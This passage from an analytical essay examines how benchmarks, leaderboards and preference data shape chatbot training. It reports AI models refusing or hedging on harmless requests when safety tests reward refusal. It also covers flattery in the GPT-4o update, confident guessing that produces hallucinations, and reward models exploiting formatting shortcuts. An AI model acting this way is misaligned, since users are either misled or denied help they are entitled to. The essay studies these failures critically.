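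Even if tune-before-test worked perfectly, it would only make the ranking on a given test fairer. If the birthday benchmark gives no credit for admitting ignorance, researchers who want to make real progress on it will still have no reason to teach a model to do so.

### Keeping the test secret

*Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines the tasks that a benchmark leaves out. It assumes that an evaluator knows only some of the tasks that matter to society, while a developer may know others from its own private tests. If the evaluator publishes a fixed list of tasks, the developer has no reason to work on anything else. The paper proves that no such list can guarantee the best result for society unless it includes every task that matters.

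They propose that the evaluator choose the tasks at random and keep them secret until the developer has finished its model. The developer then does best by preparing for everything that might be on the test, in proportion to how likely it thinks each task is. A developer that thinks the evaluator may ask unanswerable questions has a reason to teach its model to admit ignorance, even if the evaluator never thought of asking them. The result is best for society when the developer's expectations match what people need. If the developer is confident that the test will cover only mathematics and coding, secrecy gives it no reason to work on honesty.

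In Truong and colleagues' model, each round of testing also reveals some of the secret tasks. An evaluator that uses 50 new tasks a week reveals 1,000 in twenty weeks, while one that uses 10 reveals 200. But an average over 10 tasks has more than twice the random error of an average over 50, so the ranking is less reliable. They conclude that evaluators must keep adding kinds of tasks they had previously missed, because new questions from the same pool only slow the developer's learning. They illustrated the trade-off with a partly simulated experiment based on an existing benchmark rather than by observing companies.

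A noisier score also makes it more rewarding to submit many versions and publish only the best result. An evaluator that used short secret tests would therefore need to limit submissions or publish every result.

### Catching up without becoming the same

Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, studied when training toward the same tests should make developers' models alike. They assume that developers divide their investment among abilities such as mathematics and coding, and that each wants to win as many comparisons with its rivals as possible. Under these assumptions, developers that are equally good at turning investment into each ability can end up with similar models.

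Developers with different strengths may specialize instead. In one example, the first developer gets four times as much from investing in one ability as the second does, and the second has the same advantage in another ability. Each then invests only in its stronger ability, even though both abilities count equally. In this model, a slightly better score brings a slightly higher win rate rather than a sudden change in rank. Partly for this reason, the competition can reach a stable outcome if the returns on additional investment diminish enough.

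Raman and colleagues then looked at data from Arena and from OpenRouter, a service that gives users access to many companies' models. Developers improved most in the categories where they lagged behind their rivals, as we would expect if rankings influence where they invest, but they kept their distinct strengths. The leading models' scores moved closer together, while usage spread across more developers.

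Competition for rank is only one explanation for this catching up. Weak abilities may be easier to improve than strong ones, especially once rivals have shown what is possible, and customers complain about weaknesses. The lasting differences between models are evidence against the strongest version of premise 3, in which everyone trains for the same tests until their models are interchangeable. They also complicate the game that Chen and colleagues describe, because a model that is better at coding and worse at mathematics has no single correct rank.

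### Companies and the people who work for them

Chen, Truong and Raman and their colleagues all model a developer as a single agent that weighs its own costs and rewards. A company that wanted only customers would act the same way in these games as one full of researchers who wanted credit. The results therefore show how rankings can pull training toward a test, but not whether career incentives add to the pull.

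Researchers' career incentives could add to this pull if the people who choose the training receive the credit without bearing the full cost. Suppose first place would bring a company 1.5 units of extra profit but cost 2 units in computing and staff time. The company would do better not to compete. But if the team would gain credit worth 1 unit, and the effort would be a burden of only 0.2 units to its members, they would want to go ahead and might persuade their managers to agree. Credit could also have the opposite effect. Researchers may find preparing for tests dull, as French-Owen's description of his colleagues at OpenAI suggests, and do it only because managers insist.

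Meta's next steps suggest that the pressure doesn't depend on particular people. Kahn describes how Meta reorganized its AI work after Llama 4, paid $14.3 billion for 49% of the data company Scale AI and put Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, in charge of a new laboratory. Meta again published benchmark scores against its rivals when the laboratory released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026, this time acknowledging where it lagged. By September, the published scores put Muse Spark 1.3 ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 on agentic coding tasks. Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, cautioned against taking such comparisons at face value because companies often disclose little about the prompts, tools and methods behind their scores.

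## Who decides which answers count as better in preference data

Preference data doesn't come with a scoring rule as a benchmark does, so someone has to decide which of two answers is better, often without being able to check either. If researchers decide, premise 3 implies that they will favor answers that help produce results their peers can see. Premise 4 implies that the chatbot will then learn to give such answers.

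### Training labelers to agree with researchers

Researchers and labelers often disagreed about which summaries were better in an early OpenAI experiment. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler and colleagues (2019) trained a model to summarize Reddit posts. A researcher and a labeler chose the same summary as the best of four only 38% of the time, against 25% for random guessing. The labelers liked summaries that copied sentences from the post, and the model learned to copy.

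In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) aimed for summaries that were as good as possible "according to our judgments." They hired labelers because they couldn't make enough comparisons themselves. The researchers first compared many summaries, then wrote instructions. New labelers practiced on a shared set, where they sometimes learned right away which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept those who were fast enough and agreed with them often enough, answered questions in a chat room, and fired the lowest performers. On one set of comparisons, labelers ended up agreeing with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time.

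OpenAI used a similar process for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how the researchers chose about 40 contractors. Applicants flagged sensitive text, ranked answers to customers' requests, wrote replies to delicate prompts and said which groups' sensitivities they could recognize. The researchers flagged and ranked the same material, and generally looked for applicants who agreed with them at least 75% of the time. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a review of the field, describes screening labelers for agreement with experts as standard practice.

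Such a test can exclude everyone who holds a particular view. Suppose it has 100 comparisons, 20 of which ask applicants to choose between a confident but uncheckable birthday and an admission of not knowing it. The researchers always prefer the admission. On the other 80 comparisons, every applicant agrees with the researchers 60 times. An applicant who also prefers admissions scores 80% and passes, while one who prefers confident dates scores 60% and fails. Even if applicants were evenly split on the birthday comparisons, everyone hired would share the researchers' view.

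To check whether their choice of labelers had mattered, Ouyang and colleagues hired a second group without the screening test. This group preferred InstructGPT to the older GPT-3 at about the same rate as the first, which suggests that the researchers hadn't just trained a model to please people like themselves. But this was an easy choice, because GPT-3 often failed to follow instructions at all. The two groups might still have disagreed about closer cases, such as the birthday example.

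Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their own preferences shaped what the model learned: "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study." The customers who wrote the prompts also had an influence. For most of the project, OpenAI chose these customers from a waitlist that had started with its own employees, which biased the group toward the employees' networks. Ouyang and colleagues don't claim that any of these people are the right source of preferences.

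When a user asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, InstructGPT replied that there was no way to predict this accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the model hedged too much partly because they had told labelers to reward epistemic humility, meaning honesty about what one doesn't know. They didn't test other instructions, but if they are right, the example supports premise 4 and shows that a developer who rewards "I don't know" may get it in answer to easy questions.

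Another instruction, which told labelers to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness during training, seems to reflect convenience more than ambition. In the final evaluation, labelers put truthfulness and harmlessness first, which the researchers said was what they really cared about. The researchers didn't use that order in training because they would have had to decide when the model should refuse a request, and they left that decision for later.

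In one respect, InstructGPT is evidence against premise 3. Training on preferences lowered the model's scores on several public benchmarks. The team recovered most of the loss, but argued that such benchmarks were a poor guide to what customers wanted. Only about 18% of customers' requests were for classification or question answering, which are easy to score automatically. When labelers compared InstructGPT with two versions of GPT-3 trained on collections of public benchmark tasks, they preferred InstructGPT's answers 78% and 79% of the time.

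Researchers who cared only about existing leaderboards would have trained a different model. But peers can also see and compare win rates, and the researchers had selected and trained the labelers who served as the main judges. That influence over the judging is less worrying because the unscreened group reached a similar verdict.

### What labelers think the client wants

Labelers may adopt a client's views even when no one tests them for agreement. For *Between Subjectivity and Imposition*, Miceli and colleagues (2020) observed two image-labeling companies, in Buenos Aires and Sofia, and interviewed 24 people there and elsewhere in the industry. A prospective client had asked the Buenos Aires team to invent its own categories for vehicles at a gas station. The workers found this freedom uncomfortable. A quality analyst explained, "We try to guess what the client would value the most."

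Staff at both companies defined quality as doing what the client expected. Workers usually took their doubts to a superior rather than to each other, and the client had the last word. Most workers didn't feel pressured by this, because the client's labels seemed obviously right to them.

In *The Data-Production Dispositif*, Miceli and Posada (2022) found harsher conditions on online platforms. They examined 210 instruction documents and conducted 55 interviews, mostly with workers in Venezuela and Argentina. Some instructions threatened workers with a ban or no pay if their answers weren't accurate, and the client decided what counted as accurate. Workers in that position have little reason to report that an instruction is mistaken.

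These studies are mainly about images and search results, where clients often want a simple category. InstructGPT's labelers could talk to the researchers, and the 19 who answered a survey generally enjoyed the work and thought the pay was fair. But they were still doing a paid job for people who wrote the instructions and could dismiss them. Deference like this gives whoever writes the instructions more influence over a chatbot than the number of labelers would suggest, but it doesn't show whether that person is a researcher seeking credit or a product manager.

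### Models as judges

Outsiders know much less about who makes these choices today. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of what developers disclose, found a good deal about InstructGPT's labelers but no further information for GPT-4 and later work. Published research also has gaps in its reporting. *"Garbage In, Garbage Out" Revisited* (2021) examined 45 machine learning papers that involved original human labeling and found that about half didn't say enough to show what instructions the labelers had received.

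OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in general terms how the company rewarded ChatGPT's answers at the time. OpenAI combined several reward signals, which covered whether an answer was correct, helpful and safe, whether users liked it, and whether it followed the Model Spec, a public document on how OpenAI's models should behave. The company says the choice of signals and their relative weights shape the model's behavior. Whoever sets the weights may therefore have more influence than any labeler.

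Many developers also use language models as judges. In 2022, Anthropic introduced constitutional AI, in which a model compares answers according to a list of written principles. Under this method, the people who write the principles no longer have to persuade labelers to apply them, but the judging model may still misapply them or be biased.

Humans can supply a very small share of the judgments in preference data. One example is the open dataset of about 82,000 preference pairs that Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) assembled at Skywork AI, a Chinese company, and describe in *Skywork-Reward*.

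| Source of the judgment | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM, an existing reward model | 59,539 | 73% |
| People | 13,930 | 17% |
| GPT-4 | 8,504 | 10% |

Even with an automated judge, researchers changed the scores when they disagreed with them. Liu and colleagues wanted to keep the pairs with the highest ArmoRM scores, but noticed that ArmoRM often rated a small model's answers above those of much larger models. They suspected a bias, so they subtracted 0.1 from the small model's scores and 0.05 from one larger model's, which put the models in the order they had expected. They may well have been right about the bias, but the adjustment, which helped decide which pairs were used in training, was based on their belief that larger models write better answers rather than on a comparison of the answers.

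### Why work on data earns less credit

*Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* takes its title from a remark by a healthcare AI developer in India. For this study, Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues (2021), all at Google, interviewed 53 people building AI for uses such as cancer detection and landslide warnings. Twenty-three worked in or on projects in India, 16 in the United States and 14 in East and West Africa. The interviews lasted about 75 minutes each and covered how people judged their data, what went wrong and what their organizations rewarded.

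Practitioners described building new models as the way to gain prestige and advance. Papers about models attracted citations, which helped people get jobs and research residencies, while employers rarely tracked or rewarded improvements to data. The study found that 92% of interviewees had experienced at least one "data cascade," in which an early problem with data causes problems later, and 45.3% had experienced two or more in a single project. For example, developers trained models on clean images to detect eye disease, and the models failed on real images with specks of dust.

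The percentages don't show that a lack of credit caused these problems. They come from interviewees' own accounts, and the study had no comparison group whose employers rewarded data work. Interviewees also blamed deadlines, clients who wouldn't pay for good data, and courses that had taught them to use tidy datasets. None of the projects was a general chatbot, though Sambasivan and colleagues think similar problems may exist throughout AI.

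If the finding applies to chatbots, we would expect developers to reuse preference data without examining it closely and to notice errors late. Some evidence fits this. For *Understanding the Dataset Practitioners Behind Large Language Model Development*, Qian and colleagues (2024) interviewed people who prepare data for language models. All of them considered quality their biggest challenge, but they judged it largely by intuition. Model developers said they didn't look at training data unless a model's outputs surprised them.

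*RM-R1* (2025) reports that in about 30% of the Skywork preference dataset, the rejected answers consistently contained a stray formatting marker that the accepted answers lacked. A reward model could learn to choose correctly in these pairs, most of which concerned mathematics and code, by detecting the marker, without learning anything about what makes an answer good. Counting the words that appeared only in rejected answers would have revealed the problem. *RM-R1* introduces a new reward model and mentions the error in an appendix, which suggests that its authors expected little credit for finding it.

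In other cases, a team that checks its data less carefully than it could may be making a sensible choice rather than neglecting the work. Ouyang and colleagues had only one person label most comparisons, to save money. Stiennon and colleagues found that a majority of three labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, compared with 72% for a single labeler, but they usually chose to spend the money on three times as many comparisons instead. They also found that removing labelers who often disagreed with the researchers didn't improve the reward model.

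Data work can also earn credit if it raises a visible score. Liu and colleagues presented their choice of data as their main contribution, and in the paper's summary they cited first place on a leaderboard as the evidence.

### A leaderboard for the judges

The RewardBench leaderboard ranks reward models rather than chatbots. It has 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer, and measures how often a reward model scores the better one higher. The prompts cover chat, harder chat questions, safety and reasoning.

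Reward-model researchers thus want both a model that produces a good chatbot and a high RewardBench score. To find out whether a reward model produces a good chatbot, they have to train a chatbot with it and evaluate the result. A RewardBench score takes much less work to obtain, and peers can compare it immediately.

About 5,000 prompts in the original Skywork dataset overlapped with prompts in RewardBench, the test used to rank the reward models. This is contamination, not just training on the test task, but it may not have been deliberate. Language models had generated most of the dataset's prompts and may have seen the test questions during their own training. Liu and colleagues removed the overlapping prompts and retrained the reward models, which then scored slightly higher. The overlap therefore probably doesn't explain the original models' high rank, though nobody could have known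 that before the retraining.

A more serious problem is that a high score may not lead to a better chatbot. Frick and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, found that among the top reward models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce worse results when developers used them for training. The researchers had a reason to look for faults in RewardBench because they were introducing a rival benchmark. But Goodhart's law would also predict this pattern once many teams had optimized for the score.

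*RewardBench* called for more research on this link, and several of the same researchers worked on its successor, *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025). Most of the new test uses new prompts, largely from people's real conversations with chatbots, and the researchers checked that these didn't overlap with 20 widely used benchmarks. In most categories, a reward model has to pick the one good answer out of four. One category tests whether it notices factual errors, which could include an invented birthday. Leading reward models scored about 20 points lower on this test than on the original.

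*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) compared the two benchmarks by training reward models on popular preference datasets. These are the results for four of the datasets, along with those from a separate test of how well each reward model predicts people's choices.

| Training dataset | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | Predicting people's choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinity-Preference | 88.1 | 61.0 | 62.8 |
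| Magpie-Air | 87.8 | 60.2 | 61.7 |
| UltraFeedback | 85.0 | 64.7 | 64.4 |
| Tulu 2.5 | 76.7 | 55.7 | 66.6 |

Some of the drop between the benchmarks comes from the format, because random guessing gets half the questions right with two answers but only a quarter with four. The order of the datasets is more informative than the drop. A researcher who wanted a high place on the original leaderboard would have avoided Tulu 2.5, even though it led to the best predictions of people's choices of the four datasets.

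Malik and colleagues warn against just choosing the reward model with the highest score. They found that a chatbot can turn out much worse if its reward model comes from a different model family, however well that reward model scores on their benchmark. Yet they also recommend trying to raise scores on the benchmark in some uses. Its test of precise instructions borrows constraints from IFBench, a benchmark for chatbots, so a developer who picks a reward model by its score on that test is already favoring what IFBench measures.

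Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, argues that reward-model researchers have largely ignored years of earlier work on evaluation metrics, which judge text automatically. He examined citations in up to 300 papers a year from each field and found that fewer than 10% went from one field to the other. The count is approximate because it relied on keywords in titles and abstracts.

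To show what reward-model researchers were missing, Gehrmann ran a three-year-old translation metric on a test designed for reward models. The metric was far smaller than the competing large language models. On translations from English into Chinese, it chose the better one 86% of the time, compared with 80% for GPT-4o. On translations from English into German, it nearly matched the best model. It did worse on translations into English.

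Gehrmann also complains that the InstructGPT paper didn't evaluate its reward model. This is slightly unfair, because Ouyang and colleagues reported that their reward models correctly predicted 69.6% of the choices made by labelers whose data wasn't used in training. But they didn't compare the reward models with existing metrics.

Academic credit could help explain the split. Reward-model papers mostly cite work from machine learning conferences, and a researcher who wants recognition there may gain more from a new reward model than from showing that an old translation metric works just as well. But different terminology and unfamiliarity would produce the same citation pattern, and Gehrmann doesn't test these explanations against each other.

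### Length and formatting

Longer answers often win comparisons, so a model can raise its win rate by writing more. Stiennon and colleagues tried to limit this by using only posts whose original summaries were 24 to 48 tokens long. Their model still learned to write longer summaries, and length accounted for about a third of its advantage over a model trained only on examples. Even after they corrected for length, people preferred its summaries to the originals about 65% of the time.

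People may have good reason to prefer a longer answer, since it can contain more of what they need, but this is hard to separate from a liking for length itself. In 2024, Chatbot Arena introduced a correction called style control, which adds differences in length and formatting to the Bradley–Terry model used to calculate its scores.

Suppose two chatbots give equally good answers, but one writes more and wins 57% of the votes. The ordinary method would put it about 50 points ahead. If voters across the site favor longer answers by the same amount, the corrected method attributes the lead to length and gives the two chatbots equal scores. But if the longer answers were more informative, the correction would remove credit that the chatbot deserved. It also can't correct for everything voters might find charming, such as enthusiasm or praise.

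A team that wants to rank highly has an obvious reason to reward long, heavily formatted answers, like those the experimental version of Llama 4 wrote. But researchers can also earn credit by reducing the bias toward such answers. OffsetBias is a dataset whose rejected answers look polished but contain errors. Its creators published a paper about it, and Liu and colleagues used about 8,500 of its pairs to help train a reward model that took first place on RewardBench. The desire for credit seems to increase or reduce this bias, depending on which tests the researchers' peers care about.

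### Flattery and the GPT-4o update

Flattery is harder to correct because it can't be counted like words or bullet points. Sharma and colleagues reported in 2023 that people were more likely to prefer an answer if it matched the user's views, and that both people and reward models sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one. A chatbot that learns from such choices will tend to agree with its users even if nobody training it wants this. As the Olmo 3 results showed, agreement can also increase when no person has judged the pairs.

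In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that was much more sycophantic than the one it replaced. According to OpenAI, the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company began the release on Thursday, April 24, and completed it the next day. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

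The GPT-4o update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. They were meant to make better use of user feedback, the model's memory of past conversations and more recent data. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. In its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback."

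Changes can be harmless separately but harmful together. Suppose a user describes a bad business plan. An honest reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on users' ratings, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 on the main signal and 0.9 on users' ratings.

| Weight on users' ratings | Honest reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 15% | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| 30% | 0.68 | 0.69 |

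If one change moves 15% of the weight to signals that favor pleasing users, honesty still receives more reward than flattery, but flattery receives more after a second change moves another 15%.

OpenAI's tests before the release mostly looked good. Offline evaluations, which run the model on fixed sets of prompts, found no general problem. In A/B tests, which give a new version to a small number of users and compare the results, people seemed to like it. But these tests relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback the company had just added to training. A model that had learned to win approval by flattery would probably do well on them.

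OpenAI also asks experienced staff to talk with each new model, in what it calls "vibe checks." Some of these testers said GPT-4o's behavior felt slightly off. They didn't specifically report sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. The company had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while and had researchers studying related problems, such as emotional reliance, but none of its release tests measured sycophancy.

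OpenAI had to decide whether a few experts' impressions were enough reason to hold back an update with good metrics. It released the update and later called this "the wrong call." In the work on summaries, researchers had treated their own judgment as the standard and trained labelers to match it. For this update, OpenAI gave users' ratings more weight than its experts' judgment, though the experts turned out to be more accurate.

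This is good evidence for premise 4, since a change in rewards appears to have changed the behavior of a chatbot used by very many people. It isn't conclusive, because OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and didn't publish a test of how much each change contributed. It is weaker evidence for premise 3, because the ratings came from users rather than researchers' peers, and OpenAI's account describes a product decision and doesn't mention anyone's career.

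OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and treat problems with a model's behavior as a reason to stop a release, even when the numbers look good. This gives more power to testers whose work doesn't produce a score. They may still get little credit for stopping a bad release, because outsiders will never see what they prevented.

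## How scoring rules reward guessing and refusing

OpenAI missed the sycophancy in GPT-4o partly because none of its release tests measured it. A test can also mislead developers about something it does measure, if a model can score higher by behaving worse. Kalai and colleagues argue that most popular tests have this flaw, which they think helps explain why chatbots still hallucinate, or state plausible falsehoods as fact. They made the argument in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a September 2025 OpenAI preprint, and published a revised version in *Nature* in 2026.

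### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

Most tests give a model 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. Suppose the model's best guess at a birthday has probability p of being right.

- Guessing earns p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p points on average.
- Saying "I don't know" earns 0 points.

Guessing therefore scores higher on average than abstaining whenever the guess has any chance of being right, and it never scores lower. A model with no information about 1,000 people could guess their birthdays at random, get about three right and 997 wrong, and still outscore a model that answered "I don't know" every time. Giving the model a search engine doesn't change this, because guessing still raises its expected score whenever the search finds nothing.

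An evaluator can change the incentive by deducting points for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues propose choosing a confidence threshold, t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each error. "I don't know" still earns 0, so a guess is better only if

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) > 0.

Multiplying by 1 − t gives p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. The model scores best by answering only when its confidence is above the threshold. The table applies this to a model that is 60% sure of a birthday.

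| Threshold | Points lost for an error | Average score for guessing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.6 | Guess |
| 50% | 1 | 0.2 | Guess |
| 75% | 3 | −0.6 | "I don't know" |
| 90% | 9 | −3.0 | "I don't know" |

Examiners have long used such penalties on people, including in earlier versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues want evaluators to add them to well-known tests and to state the threshold in each question's instructions. If the penalty is hidden, a small one favors bold models and a large one favors cautious models. A model that knows the threshold can adjust to it, so the same model can be the best at every threshold. Ideally the penalty would match the harm an error does, but that harm depends on who is asking and why, so Kalai and colleagues would accept a somewhat arbitrary number.

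A model may learn to be careful only when the instructions mention a penalty. People who ask a chatbot for someone's birthday don't mention a penalty, so developers would still have to decide how sure the chatbot should be before it answers.

### Nine tests out of ten

Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular evaluations and found that nine grade answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know." The nine include SWE-bench, the multiple-choice tests GPQA and MMLU-Pro, and Humanity's Last Exam, which has very hard questions from many disciplines. The exception is WildBench, in which a language model rates replies to real users' requests on a scale of 1 to 10. Even there, the rubric suggests that admitting ignorance may score lower than a fair reply containing made-up facts. Language models grade four of the ten evaluations and sometimes mark confident wrong answers as correct,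 which further rewards guessing.

The count probably overstates the problem, because guessing isn't equally harmful on all ten. "I don't know" would be an odd reply to most IFEval instructions. A failed bug fix on SWE-bench does little harm if a programmer would have tested it before using it. Similarly, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), an announcement by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, says that attempts that might fail are useful in coding, but that a model should never make up facts. The argument is strongest for factual questions whose answers the user can't easily check, like the one about the birthday.

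### How a small penalty reverses a ranking

OpenAI illustrated the argument with two of its own models' results on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The figures are from 2025, and both models are now outdated.

| Per 100 questions | GPT-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini (older) |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22 | 24 |
| Wrong | 26 | 75 |
| No answer | 52 | 1 |
| Score with no penalty | 22 | 24 |
| Score with a one-point penalty | −4 | −51 |

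Scoring by accuracy alone ranks the older model first, although it was wrong nearly three times as often. Subtracting one point for each wrong answer puts the newer model far ahead. The older model gave 2 more right answers and 49 more wrong ones, so any penalty above 2/49 of a point, or about 0.04, is enough to reverse the order. Anyone who thinks a wrong answer does at least a twentieth as much harm as a right answer does good should therefore prefer the newer model.

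With the one-point penalty, however, both models would score lower than a model that never answered anything, which would score 0 but which few people would want to use. Under this rule, a wrong answer counts against a model as much as a right answer counts for it, but someone who can check a date in seconds might prefer a chatbot that always tries to answer.

### Rankings that count errors

Some prominent rankings now penalize errors. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), all at Artificial Analysis, introduced *AA-Omniscience*, a test of 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its main score adds a point for a right answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer and doesn't change if the model declines. By the derivation above, a model should answer when it is more than 50% sure.

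When the test came out in November 2025, all but three models gave more wrong answers than right ones, so they would have scored higher by declining every question. xAI's Grok 4 was the most accurate, but Anthropic's Claude 4.1 Opus had the best net score because its hallucination rate was lower. That rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model either got wrong or declined. Google's Gemini 3 Pro soon took the lead with a net score of 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, which counted four positive scores among 40 models.

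Scores are much higher now. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, introduced in October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads with a net score of 54. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%, but ranks third with a net score of 46. The published figures are enough to work out roughly how the two models' answers differ.

| | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
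| Right | 59% | 68% |
| Wrong | 5% | 22% |
| Declined or only partly answered | 37% | 10% |
| Net score | 54 | 46 |
| Hallucination rate | 11% | 69% |

The SimpleQA pattern recurs here with models that can answer far more questions correctly. The more accurate model gives more than four times as many wrong answers as the other, and which one ranks first depends on whether the score penalizes errors.

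Wrong answers do count in Artificial Analysis' overall ranking of models. According to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy on this test makes up 10% of the overall score, and avoiding hallucinations makes up another 5%. By my calculation, Carbon earns about 10.3 of those 15 points and Fable 5.1 earns about 8.4, so a developer whose model guesses freely loses points. But another 10% of the score comes from a revised version of Humanity's Last Exam, which still gives no credit for admitting ignorance.

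The new measures can be misleading too. A model that declined every question would have a hallucination rate of zero. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, at 4%, but its absence from the top three by net score implies that it answered fewer than half of the questions correctly. The combined 15 points can also fall when a model learns more. If Fable 5.1 learned the answers to a tenth of the questions it had declined and made no new errors, its hallucination rate would rise from 69% to 71%, because the same number of errors would be divided by a smaller number of wrong or declined questions. Its combined points would fall slightly as a result.

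Another of the company's tests, which isn't part of the overall ranking, asks AI agents to draft legal documents. An agent scores zero on a task if its documents contain even one material hallucination, such as a quotation that isn't in the case file. It also scores zero if it gives up or leaves out something the graders require. An agent that can't find a required fact therefore loses nothing by inventing one, and it gains if the checker misses the invention. The rule does discourage embellishing a draft that would otherwise pass, but honesty would be the better choice for a stuck agent only if giving up scored higher than being caught inventing a fact.

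### What the proof leaves open

The proof concerns a test-taker who knows the scoring rule and wants the highest score. It explains chatbots' behavior only if developers train toward such scores (premise 3) and that training makes models guess when they talk to users (premise 4). Kalai and colleagues argue for both premises but don't report an experiment in which someone changed a scoreboard and developers responded. OpenAI does say that accuracy-only scoreboards motivate developers to build models that guess, and it is in a position to know because it builds such models.

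The evidence for premise 4 is better. In the experiments described earlier, training with right-or-wrong rewards made models overconfident. The preprint also reproduces charts showing that GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy well after pretraining but less well after reinforcement learning. However, that reinforcement learning relied heavily on human preferences, so the change may have come from people's liking for confident answers rather than from benchmark scores.

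Developers can also resist the pressure to reward guessing. In November 2025, Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Haiku had a hallucination rate below 30%, while the rates for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were more than three times as high. All three companies faced the same accuracy-based tests, so those tests can't explain the difference. OpenAI also released GPT-5-thinking-mini despite its slightly lower accuracy, and publicized the comparison.

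The net score has existed only since November 2025, which allows a rough before-and-after test. If developers train toward whatever rankings measure, hallucination rates should have fallen since then, and they have. The lowest rate went from over 25% to 4% in about eleven months, and the best net score rose by about 40 points even though the new version leaves out questions that had become too easy. Memorized answers don't seem to explain the improvement. Artificial Analysis had published 600 of the original questions, but when it launched the new version, 86 models scored about the same on public questions as on private ones.

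This fits premise 3, but developers also had other reasons to reduce hallucinations. Customers complain about invented facts, and a lawyer or doctor may stop using a chatbot that produces them. To tell these explanations apart, we would need to see whether models improved less on kinds of error that no ranking counts. Even that would not show that anybody was seeking credit, since evaluators may keep right-or-wrong grading just for convenience.

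### Why a better rule may not spread

Suppose two laboratories have equally good models. On a test of 100 questions, each model can answer 50 correctly without guessing. If it guesses at the rest, it gets 5 right and 45 wrong. The test counts only right answers.

| | Laboratory A's score | Laboratory B's score | False answers from the two models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both models guess | 55 | 55 | 90 |
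| Only B's model guesses | 50 | 55 | 45 |
| Neither model guesses | 50 | 50 | 0 |

The laboratories tie whether both models guess or neither does, so neither laboratory loses rank if both models stop guessing. But if only one model stops, its laboratory falls behind, and if neither model is guessing, either laboratory can take the lead by having its model start again. As in the ranking game described earlier, laboratories can keep doing something that gains them nothing as a group.

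Adding one test that penalizes errors may not be enough. With a one-point penalty, guessing would lower a model's score on that test from 50 to 10. But if a ranking averages this test with nine others that count only right answers, a model that guesses loses 40 points on the first test and gains 5 on each of the others, for a net gain of 5 points across the ten tests. For this reason, OpenAI wants evaluators to change the main tests instead of adding a few new ones. The preprint quotes Stanford's 2025 AI Index, which said that hallucination benchmarks "have struggled to gain traction within the AI community."

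The publisher of a widely read ranking can change the scoring rule for everyone at once, as Artificial Analysis partly did. But developers can still advertise whichever scores make their models look good, and a publisher that ranks popular models low may lose readers to one that ranks them higher.

A separate ranking for hallucinations can also help by giving a laboratory that trails on other measures a chance to lead. The Decoder reported that xAI's Grok 4.20 trailed the latest models in overall performance but declined or gave only a partial answer on 78% of the questions it couldn't get right, a record at the time. The model's willingness to admit ignorance brought xAI press coverage, and a researcher who had worked on that behavior could point to a result that peers could see and compare. In this case, a desire for credit could encourage honesty.

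### When refusing raises the score

Safety tests can have the opposite fault and reward refusing. Suppose a test counts how many of 100 dangerous requests a model refuses. A model that refuses every request, including harmless ones, will get full marks, just as a model that never answers has a hallucination rate of zero.

The same kind of arithmetic shows when a model should refuse a request. Let q be the chance that the request is harmful, H the penalty for answering a harmful request and R the penalty for refusing a harmless one. The model should refuse if qH is greater than (1 − q)R, or equivalently if q is greater than R/(R + H). If answering a harmful request is nine times as bad as refusing a harmless one, the model should refuse when the chance of harm is above 10%. A test that contains only harmful requests in effect sets R to zero, so the model scores best by refusing whenever there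 is any chance of harm.

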